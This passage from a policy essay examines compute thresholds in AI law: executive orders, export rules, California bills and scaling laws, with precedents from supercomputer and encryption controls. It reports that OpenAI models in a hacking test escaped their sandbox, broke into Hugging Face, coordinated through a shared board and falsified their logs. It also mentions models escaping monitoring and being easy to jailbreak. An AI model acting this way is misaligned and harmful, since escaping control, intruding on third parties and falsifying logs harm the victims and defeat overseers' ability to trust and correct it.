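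Possession triggered the reporting duty, so even an owner who left the machines switched off would have had to report them. An idle cluster performs no arithmetic, so the duty is accurately described as "regulating computers", not "regulating math". The duty was light, and it affected very few owners because 10^20 operations a second requires about 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running at full speed in a common 16-bit number format.

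The order did not say which number format to use, as Data Center Dynamics noted. The A100 is twice as fast with 8-bit whole numbers as in the 16-bit format, so the owner of 200,000 A100s would have been above the threshold when measured in 8-bit and below it in 16-bit. That is a serious flaw in a duty that depends entirely on what somebody owns.

The same section of the order required the Commerce Department to propose rules for cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet. American providers would have had to report when foreign customers trained large AI models that might be useful for cyberattacks, and identify those customers. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to verify the identity of every foreign person who opened an account, and keep records of how they paid, when they logged in, and from which internet addresses.

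The rule for resellers had no compute threshold. The order presented it as a defence against foreign hackers, who can rent American servers to hide where an attack comes from, but it would also have applied to a foreign student renting one small server. It therefore comes much closer to monitoring ordinary computing than the 10^26 threshold, which applies to companies that spend $70 million on a training run. Anyone who worries about governments watching what people do with computers has more reason to object to the reseller rule.

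### The 2025 export rule on model weights

A week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department restricted the product of training, a model's weights. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, describes a new export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure the government could adjust, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the licence requirement for the weights applied worldwide, with some exceptions.

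The export rule came closer than SB 53 to what people fear when they hear "regulating math". SB 53 requires a company to disclose information about a model but lets it do what it likes with the weights. The export rule would have required a company without an applicable exception to get the government's permission before sending the weights, which are a list of numbers, abroad. The rule controlled a mathematical object directly, although American export law had long restricted some software and technical data in a similar way.

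The licence requirement also went against Heim and Koessler's advice, because the number of operations alone triggered it, with no test of what the model could do. Their exception for thresholds that affect only a few rich companies offers some defence of the requirement.

The rule controlled only closed model weights, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). A company could therefore have published its weights without a licence, but might have needed one to transfer them privately to a single foreign customer. That exemption is reasonable if the purpose is to keep valuable secrets from rival countries, since published weights are no longer secret. But it makes little sense as protection against misuse, because publication gives the weights to everyone who might misuse them.

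Companies never had to comply. They had until 15 May 2025, but by then the Trump administration had told its officials not to enforce the rule. It also said it would formally rescind and replace the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

### A cap on AI that improves AI

None of these rules limited how much anyone could compute. A California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, which Attorney General Rob Bonta and state senator Josh Becker call the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would set such a limit for one purpose. Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* presents the bill as a way to make safety keep pace with innovation, and CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes its limits as "speed limits".

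The bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would cap the share of computing power that a leading developer may devote to this work. A developer would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Developers would publish monthly reports on how much computing they devote to safety and to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the reports. Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but did not name them.

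Like the speed limit and unlike the second exit, this bill would restrict the activity itself. A laboratory at its cap would have to do less of this kind of computing, or at least expand its other work, and could not comply by writing another report instead. Horowitz's complaint that regulating models can mean "saying you can't do enough math" describes this bill fairly well, though it described SB 53 poorly. LeCun's objection to regulating research and development also applies, since the bill would limit work a company does for itself before it has a product to sell.

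However, the cap limits only the share of computing used for self-improvement, not the total amount. Suppose the limit were 20% and a laboratory performed 10^28 operations a year. It could use 2 × 10^27 of them for self-improvement, and twice as many if it doubled its computing. The cap would therefore slow self-improvement relative to the laboratory's other work, but self-improvement could still grow.

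The cap would also treat computation differently depending on its purpose. Officials would have to decide what each block of computing was for, and two identical training runs could fall on different sides of the line because one was meant to produce a model that is better at AI research and the other a model that is better at customer service. The bill thus resembles what Ng and Andreessen say they want, a law that looks at how people use a technology. Such a law can be much harder to apply than one that counts the operations in a training run. A model that writes software for paying customers can also write it for the laboratory's own researchers, and a company near its cap would have a strong incentive to describe the work as something else.

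Focal News reports that Bonta's office sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor the testing of its models, and that OpenAI has acknowledged 79 further incidents involving lost control of models or access to outside networks. These incidents support the parts of Bonta and Becker's bill on security and independent checks better than they support its cap on self-improvement, because a model can break out of a badly built test without having helped to design its successor.

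The idea has still spread quickly. In November, Governor Newsom published recommendations that included a power to cap the development and use of self-improving AI, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) reports that Congressman Ro Khanna has planned a federal ban on such systems, with criminal penalties, until safeguards exist. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package, also announced on 7 December, that includes a temporary moratorium. None of these proposals is law, but critics who warned that reporting duties would lead to limits on computing can now point to bills.

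### Whether preparation counts as conduct

A critic can accept that SB 53 uses arithmetic only as a trigger and still object to the law because the activity it identifies, training a frontier model, has not hurt anyone. The trained model might be dangerous, and the remaining disagreement is whether the law may apply at that point or only after somebody causes harm.

A compute threshold is more like a drink-driving law than a law against attempted burglary. Criminal law often punishes people who intend harm before they cause any, as it does with attempted burglary, but AI companies don't train models in order to cause catastrophes. A drunk driver usually doesn't intend harm either, and still breaks the law if he gets home safely, because driving in that state puts other people at risk. The offence also depends on a number, which in most American states is a blood alcohol level of 0.08%.

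Some libertarians accept this kind of law. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick accepted that a community may forbid an activity because it is too risky, if it compensates the people the ban disadvantages, such as a person with epilepsy who may not drive. So the view that law may respond only to completed harm limits the law more than one of the best-known libertarian theories does, and anyone who holds it would also have to oppose drink-driving laws.

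Critics have a stronger argument when they ask how much evidence of risk a government needs before it regulates. Heim and Koessler concede that regulators impose requirements on these models because the models might pose a high level of risk, not because anyone is sure they do. Possible danger alone is too weak a reason to regulate, because it applies to almost any new technology.

The answer depends on what the law requires. When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, the developer is best placed to find out, and requiring it to test the model and report the results helps reduce the uncertainty. SB 53 includes such a duty, which can apply before anyone is hurt. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A licence requirement or a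 cap on research is different because it burdens the developer even if the model proves safe. The Bonta–Becker bill therefore needs much stronger evidence to justify it than SB 53 does.

Decades of studies comparing drivers' blood alcohol with their crash rates support the drink-driving limit, but no such evidence supports the threshold of 10^26 operations. The executive order's drafters chose that figure to cover future models. In July 2024, nine months after President Biden signed the order, Heim and Koessler knew of no model that a developer had officially reported as exceeding it.

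## Does the number of operations track danger?

The number of operations used to train a model is a loose guide to how dangerous it is. One version of the "regulating math" objection claims that it is no guide at all, which is false if taken literally. Nobody expects a model trained with 10^21 operations to find serious flaws in an operating system, and the models that did so in 2026 were far larger. But the connection weakens as researchers learn to achieve more with the same computing, so a threshold that is sensible when a legislature adopts it can miss important models three years later.

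### What scaling laws predict

The case for counting operations rests on a regularity called a scaling law. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, published the best-known version in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls smoothly as training compute grows, provided the developer chooses the model's size well and has enough data:

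loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of 11%. This pattern held over many orders of magnitude, and laboratories relied on it when deciding to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on single training runs.

The law holds only for a given way of training. In 2022, Google DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the tokens, and it beat Gopher on almost every test.

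Loss is also an average over all kinds of text. Skill at breaking into computers affects only a tiny part of that average, so a forecast of the loss doesn't show how many operations it takes before a model can hack competently.

Still, when companies use similar methods, the most capable models tend to be those trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, said this had consistently been true of frontier language models, citing GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 as models with similar abilities and similar training compute. That was a fair description of the field in 2024.

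### Hooker's 2024 critique

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, thought governments were relying on this pattern just as it was breaking down. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asks whether a model's risks change at a particular amount of compute. She concludes that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that thresholds in their existing form would probably fail to reduce risk.

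Much of Hooker's evidence consists of small models that outperform larger, older ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, from 2023. By the usual rule of thumb, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train and Llama took about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as many. She also lists ways to improve a model that add little or nothing to the number of training operations, such as choosing better data, giving the model tools, or using more computation when it answers.

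In 2024, defenders of thresholds could reasonably reply that Falcon had never been among the world's best models, so a newer small model that beat it didn't show that small models could match the best models of the day. The laws were meant to catch new abilities where they first appeared, which was still in the largest models.

The reply got weaker over the next year. Transformer's article had already conceded that training compute might be becoming less important, since OpenAI's o1 "thinks" at length before it answers. In October, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It named the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of what the threshold missed. US government testers had found DeepSeek's latest models far easier to hijack, or to persuade to ignore their safeguards, than similar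 American ones.

DeepSeek built those models on one called V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, a thirtieth of the American threshold. The example counts less against scaling laws than it appears to, because weak safeguards don't imply strong abilities. Compute is at best a guide to what a model can do, and a developer can put good or bad safeguards on a model of any size.

Hooker did not want to abandon regulation. She recommended thresholds that move with the field, combined with other indicators of risk.

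### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, a fall of slightly less than threefold a year. The estimate is based on results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. The plausible range for the halving time is wide, from 5 to 14 months.

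Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations. If the number of operations needed to reproduce it falls threefold a year, another developer needs about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and about 1.1 × 10^25 after two. The table shows the same calculation for the slow and fast ends of the range.

| Years after the first model | Halving every 14 months | Threefold fall each year | Halving every 5 months |
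|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 9.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 |

A developer who repeats the feat falls below the American threshold almost immediately in every column. Even the European threshold of 10^25 stops covering such a model after two to four years at the two slower rates.

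The estimate measures how well models predict ordinary text, which may improve at a different rate from skill in biology or hacking. The gains may also be smaller for small developers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the improvement they could explain came from methods that help more as a developer uses more compute. If so, a hobbyist is further from a dangerous model than the table suggests, while a company just below the threshold may be closer.

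Estimates for 2026 are mostly guesses. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov put the gain from methods that became available that year at about threefold. This matches the older rate, but it is one outsider's inference from charts the companies had published.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, McCandlish, now a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI abilities, and some had used far fewer operations, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. According to the forum discussion, McCandlish's figure includes the stages after pre-training, which the state laws also count.

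Laboratories usually keep secret how many operations they use to train their models, and McCandlish said that outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's totals. Nesov, for example, had guessed about 3 × 10^26 operations for the Claude Opus 4 models, but now thought that several of them were below 10^26. Heim and Koessler said that one advantage of compute is that outsiders can check it. A cloud company or an inspector with access to the records can do so, but the public evidently can't.

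The disclosure bears on Hooker's argument because some of the models McCandlish described were at the frontier when Anthropic released them, whereas the small models she cited had caught up with large ones from an earlier year. A threshold meant to cover new abilities where they first appear was therefore missing some of them.

SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic, because one model above the threshold is enough to bring a company under the law, and Nesov thinks that the most powerful Claude models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded it. But the law requires a published report on release only for models above the threshold, so Anthropic could release a Claude model below it without one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of producing evidence about AI risks for later laws. It produces less of that evidence if many of the most capable models are below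 the threshold.

If Nesov is right about Mythos, the threshold covered the model with the most alarming abilities. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that an early version, Mythos Preview, found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. McCandlish still regards computing as an important input to AI research. The evidence therefore fits the view that the number of operations identifies the extreme cases but often misjudges less extreme ones. Nesov's numbers suggest this won't last. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, as he supposes, an equally capable model would take about 10^26 with the methods of 2026.

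Anthropic has something to gain from disclosing how efficiently it trains its models. But McCandlish used the disclosure to argue for a lower threshold, which he expected to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have kept its models small to avoid the law, as some critics quoted by Brookings feared companies would.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack

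In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and data, found that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in its systems within hours. The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released.

OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, with their safety filters switched off, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models had no route to the internet except an internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, then moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials. A later investigation cited by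 Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found that some 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board, about 700 of them had joined the attack, and agents had falsified parts of their activity logs.

California's law did not require OpenAI to report any of this. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He was referring to the seriousness of the incident, not to 10^26 operations. Like Anthropic's testing incidents, the attack caused no death, injury or catastrophe.

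SB 53's provision on models that deceive their developers might still seem to apply, since the agents falsified logs. KQED says the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers tests designed to provoke such deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion didn't apply. Even then, the state would have had to show that the behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

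According to 凤凰网, McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the incident outside regulation. The threshold could also have been an obstacle, because the definition of an incident refers mainly to frontier models. If the OpenAI models used fewer than 10^26 operations, most of the definition could not have applied to them. OpenAI has not disclosed their totals. But a lower threshold would not have been enough, because the definition would still have excluded an attack that hurt nobody.

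Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the attack. The bill's definition of an incident was broader and included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. But SB 1047 used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so Wiener's claim also depends on operation counts that OpenAI hasn't published.

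OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and testing, and to make developers watch for behaviour that could breach another company's security. These changes would fix the gap that the incident exposed most clearly, without requiring a different compute threshold.

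### California's review

On 18 November, California published recommendations from a review that Governor Newsom had ordered. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists state safety standards, independent testing through training and release, wider incident reporting, and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. It lists no new compute threshold.

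Under the announcement, the standards would apply to "all AI developers". If the legislature took that literally, it would not need to count operations, but a three-person start-up would have to meet standards written with OpenAI in mind. Lawmakers will almost certainly want to exempt small companies, and will then again have to choose a criterion for which developers the standards cover.

The Department of Technology's yearly review of SB 53's definitions covers the computing threshold. The first deadline is 1 January 2027, four weeks after McCandlish's disclosure, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. In the findings included in AGORA's text of SB 53, the legislature wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

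### Lower thresholds and moving ones

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework, written mainly for the federal government. It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if they also had more than $500 million in yearly revenue from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

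If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about two years and one month of progress. The proposal therefore needs regular updating and includes a yearly review. It also says that a threshold based on abilities may eventually make sense.

Anthropic's proposal improves on SB 53's trigger, but it would not have required a report on the Hugging Face attack either. Its definition of a critical safety incident closely follows SB 53's, including the requirement that a developer's loss of control of a model cause death or injury.

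David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that Anthropic's scope would reach start-ups. A rule based only on 10^25 operations could, since many start-ups can raise the $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a run of that size. The financial conditions exclude nearly all of them, but would still cover a new laboratory that has no customers and spends more than $1 billion a year. It is debatable whether such a company deserves the sympathy people usually feel for start-ups.

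The number of models a threshold covers also matters. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. A moving threshold, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the operations used in the largest training run so far, would cover a much steadier number, about 14 to 16 new models a year.

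A moving threshold rises as companies train larger models, while Anthropic's proposal lowers the threshold. Either can be reasonable, depending on the aim. Lawmakers who want to examine each new generation of the largest models should let the threshold rise. If they want to cover every model that can help with a bioweapon, they should lower it as such models become cheaper to train, and it would eventually cover a great many developers. McCandlish's disclosure is a problem for the moving threshold too, because a very efficient company could be at the frontier with less than a tenth of its largest rival's compute.

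### Spending, prediction error and tests of ability

Lawmakers could stop counting operations and base the rules only on the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes this, with spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. A large laboratory would then have duties for everything it builds, including efficient models and models still in testing.

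Another candidate is the loss from pre-training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt shared limits based partly on loss, and not pass a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss has one clear advantage over compute. Better training methods lower it, so a developer can't avoid reaching the limit by becoming more efficient. But Kaplan points out that loss doesn't reflect what models learn from reinforcement learning, such as how to write code and solve scientific problems. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

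The most direct alternative is a capability threshold, a trigger based on what a model can do in tests. Companies already use such thresholds voluntarily. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on its Astra model because the model had reached a level at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own.

Transformer objects that somebody has to decide which models to test. If the law required thorough tests of every new model, start-ups would pay for thousands of evaluations of models that were very unlikely to be dangerous, and only the largest companies could easily afford it. The article therefore proposes using a compute threshold to select models for testing and the test results to decide what happens next, much as Heim and Koessler do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the 2025 expert study behind SB 53, likewise recommended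 combining compute with other measures. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent critic of SB 1047, was one of the study's leaders.

Timing is harder to solve, because tests for dangerous abilities need a trained model, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during such a test. A law that applies only after a model has shown dangerous abilities would not require the developer to run the test safely, so lawmakers would need another trigger for that stage.

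The table applies four of these triggers to hypothetical developers, none of which has trained any other large model. The SB 53 column refers to the heavier duties.

| Developer and model | SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal | Research spending over $1 billion | Test of abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory: $5 billion in revenue, $4 billion in research spending, frontier model at 8 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model does dangerously well |
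| New laboratory: no revenue, $1.5 billion in research spending, model at 4 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes | Same |
| Start-up: $40 million in revenue, $100 million in research spending, model at 3 × 10^25 | No | No | No | Same |
| Small firm: a specialised hacking model at 5 × 10^23 | No | No | No | Same |

Only a test of abilities could catch the small firm, and only if the law required the firm to run one. Exempting small developers leaves that gap open. This may be acceptable while dangerous abilities remain expensive to develop, but it will get harder to defend as they become cheaper.

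### Why a poor proxy doesn't prove the slogan

The weaknesses of compute as a measure of danger do not by themselves support the "regulating math" objection. Bank regulation has faced similar criticism of its thresholds. In 2018, Congress raised the asset level at which American banks automatically face stricter federal supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in 2023. Many people concluded that the threshold was too high, or that size was a poor measure of a bank's risk, but nobody took either problem as evidence that the law regulated arithmetic rather than banks.

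McCandlish's evidence similarly supports a lower threshold or a different trigger. It shows that the law covers too little, whereas people who use the "regulating math" slogan object that it covers too much. A critic can hold both views, but evidence that the law misses dangerous models is a poor reason to regulate less.

Replacing the operation count with a different threshold helps show what critics object to. If California replaced the 10^26 threshold in SB 53 with annual spending of more than $1 billion on AI research, the law would no longer mention arithmetic, but much the same companies would have to publish much the same documents. This should satisfy anyone who objected only to counting operations. It probably would not satisfy Andreessen, who wants the law to regulate uses, or LeCun, who objects to rules on research and development.

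Capability thresholds answer Hooker's objection if the tests are good, and they fit Newsom's request in his veto message for an assessment of a system's actual risks. Ng has accepted voluntary sharing of frontier models with the government, but he would probably object to compulsory tests.

People who fear government control of knowledge have some reason to prefer a threshold based on the number of operations, because it doesn't depend on what a model has learned. Under a capability threshold, officials have to decide which abilities are dangerous, write questions about pathogens or computer break-ins, and impose duties because a model answers them too well. That approach is closer to the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons than SB 53's threshold is.

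## Earlier rules on supercomputers, encryption and software

Long before anyone proposed a compute threshold for AI, the United States restricted exports of computers based on their operations per second and exports of encryption software based on the number of bits in its keys. Technology overtook both limits within a few years, so they look like warnings for anyone basing an AI law on a number. Two other legal disputes about mathematics don't involve numerical limits. One is about whether anyone can patent a formula, and the other is about whether the government can impose sanctions on a program that nobody owns.

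### Export limits on fast computers

American officials feared that China, Russia and other countries would use fast computers to design better nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft. Exporters therefore needed a licence for computers above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that a higher MTOPS figure means more raw speed but does not show how well a machine will perform a particular task. The rule covered only exports, and anyone in the United States could own and use a supercomputer.

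From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan could have any computer without a licence, while those in Iran and North Korea could get no fast computers at all in practice. Most of the argument concerned the third tier, about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace how the limit rose:

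| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports in general |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports in general |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in the third tier (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | The same (6,500 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in the third tier |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in the third tier |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
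| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in about eight years, which means that it doubled roughly every ten months.

The figure of 7,000 MTOPS had some connection with danger, because a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments had concluded that computers above that level were important for designing stealth weapons and other advanced arms. The study also found that the government could no longer control machines of around 4,000 MTOPS, and projected that this uncontrollable level would rise to 7,500 by early 1997.

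The government based later limits on computers it expected to reach the market soon. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), it chose 28,000 MTOPS because manufacturers expected an ordinary eight-processor computer to reach 26,000 early the next year. The limit of 190,000 matched a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. An industry coalition, co-chaired in 2000 by a Unisys executive, had asked for the increase, and the president's report to Congress named ten companies that would supposedly sell such servers in early 2002. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), auditors contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making them.

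Defense officials told the auditors that the administration chose 190,000 MTOPS because of the market and what it believed it could control. Computers at or below that level met 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. A 2001 government study had concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. McLoughlin and Fergusson add that American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer, and that physicists designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules.

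### The Power Mac G4

The most famous product caught by the limit was the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for publishers and designers. Apple (1999) announced it on 31 August 1999 as the first personal computer to perform more than a billion floating-point operations per second. TechJunkie, a technology site, rates the 450-megahertz version at 2,775 MTOPS, above the 2,000 MTOPS limit then in force. President Clinton had announced higher limits in July, but the law gave Congress about six months to review them before they took effect. At a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives that autumn, a member said the review would end on 23 January 2000.

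Apple used the problem in an advertisement. The narrator said that the government had classified a personal computer "as a weapon" for the first time, according to *This week the Macintosh turned 40*, a Pessimists Archive newsletter that also compares the episode with computing limits for AI. Unisys executive Dan Hoydysh, testifying to the Senate for the industry coalition, said that Apple had been unable to sell the G4 in over 50 countries (*Statement of Dan Hoydysh*, 2000).

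Both accounts exaggerate the law. Export rules treated computers as dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, and listed munitions separately. The licence limit for civilian buyers in the third tier was 7,000 MTOPS, far above the G4's rating. At 2,000 MTOPS, an exporter needed a licence for military buyers. For other buyers, it had to notify the Commerce Department and wait ten days, and needed a licence only if an agency objected.

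For computers sold in shops, though, a notice and a ten-day wait for each sale may have been nearly as bad as a ban. A duty to notify can be a heavy burden for a mass-market product, but the AI laws apply to a few companies that release a few large models a year.

In response, the Senate voted 86 to 11 to cut Congress's review period from six months to 60 days, after a similar vote in the House (Computerworld, 2000). Hoydysh had pointed out that Congress allowed itself only 30 days to review the removal of tanks or missiles from the munitions list.

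The G4 is a weak precedent for the claim that AI thresholds will soon apply to hobbyists, because at a billion operations a second it would need more than three billion years to perform 10^26 operations. It is a better precedent for the concern that limits are updated too slowly, because officials had already agreed that the old limit was obsolete when Apple ran into it. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new AI threshold, and the legislature may take much longer than six months to pass one.

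### What the auditors found

GAO concluded in 2000 that the computer controls were ineffective. They applied to single machines, so a buyer could build a cluster by linking many slower computers that didn't need a licence. Engineers had already used ordinary parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit.

The auditors also considered the unit outdated because it depended mainly on a processor's clock rate and ignored factors such as how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. Two computers of equal ability could therefore fall on different sides of the limit.

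The Commerce Department received only 16 applications in 2001 for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and approved all but one. Officials learned little from licences about what happened after a sale. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the rules, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. In January 2002, American officials still had more than 700 inspections to carry out in China, partly because the Chinese government decided when they could visit.

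Experts disagreed about the remedy. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, wanted to abolish the controls, arguing that no technical measure could capture the performance of linked machines. Others thought an imperfect measure was better than none. The auditors wanted a better measure and a proper study of the risks. In 2002 they criticised the latest increase in the limit and stressed that clusters were hard to operate. That is in tension with their earlier finding that clusters had made the limit pointless.

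The government kept the controls but changed the unit used to measure a computer's performance. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) describes the new unit, the weighted teraflop, which counts trillions of floating-point operations a second and adjusts for a machine's design. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops. The Commerce Department had attached extensive conditions to exports of 29 computers since 2002, and 28 of them could now go to countries such as China without a licence. GAO again found that the president had not assessed the effect on national security.

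Clustering does not defeat an AI threshold in the same way. Developers already train frontier models on clusters, and the law adds up the operations on every chip. The total also measures work done on a particular model, whereas MTOPS measured a machine's theoretical speed, regardless of how it was used. The cluster-reporting rule in President Biden's executive order was closer to the old export limit because it also applied to theoretical speed.

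The auditors' complaint about evidence applies better to AI thresholds. They objected that officials had not worked out which military uses became possible at which computer speeds. Similarly, nobody has yet worked out which dangerous abilities appear at 10^26 operations.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Academics began publishing work on encryption in the 1970s. According to Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, the National Security Agency hoped for legal power over this research like the government's power over atomic secrets. A committee set up to study the problem proposed only that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers. The government then concentrated on controlling exports.

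Until 1996 most encryption software was legally a munition, and exporters needed a separate licence for each product and customer. In 1992 the government agreed to quick approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. A bit is a 0 or a 1, so each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a personal computer of 1992 could try them all in about a month. A 56-bit key has about 65,000 (2^16) times as many, so the same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years.

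The government kept its limits as the technology advanced. From 1996 it allowed exports of 56-bit encryption software if the manufacturer promised to develop a system that let the authorities recover keys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. It dropped that condition in September 1998, by which time customers wanted 128-bit encryption. Two months earlier, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine costing less than $250,000.

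The export limits also weakened encryption within the United States, though no American law restricted its use there. Computer companies made more than half their sales abroad and did not want to build a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. Diffie and Landau argue that this domestic effect became at least as important to the government as the effect abroad.

The controls became notorious through a case that began in June 1991, when somebody posted a program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, on the internet. Phil Zimmermann had written it to use keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Exporting it without a licence carried up to 51 months in prison, according to the journalist Charles Arthur. Prosecutors closed their three-year investigation in January 1996 without giving a reason. The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* reported at the time that, according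 to his lawyer, Zimmermann had given the program to friends as "a political statement" and never intentionally exported it.

Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily, and the government did not try to stop it. Officials were therefore treating the code as a munition when it was on a disk but not when it was printed. Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger challenged the controls in court as restrictions on speech.

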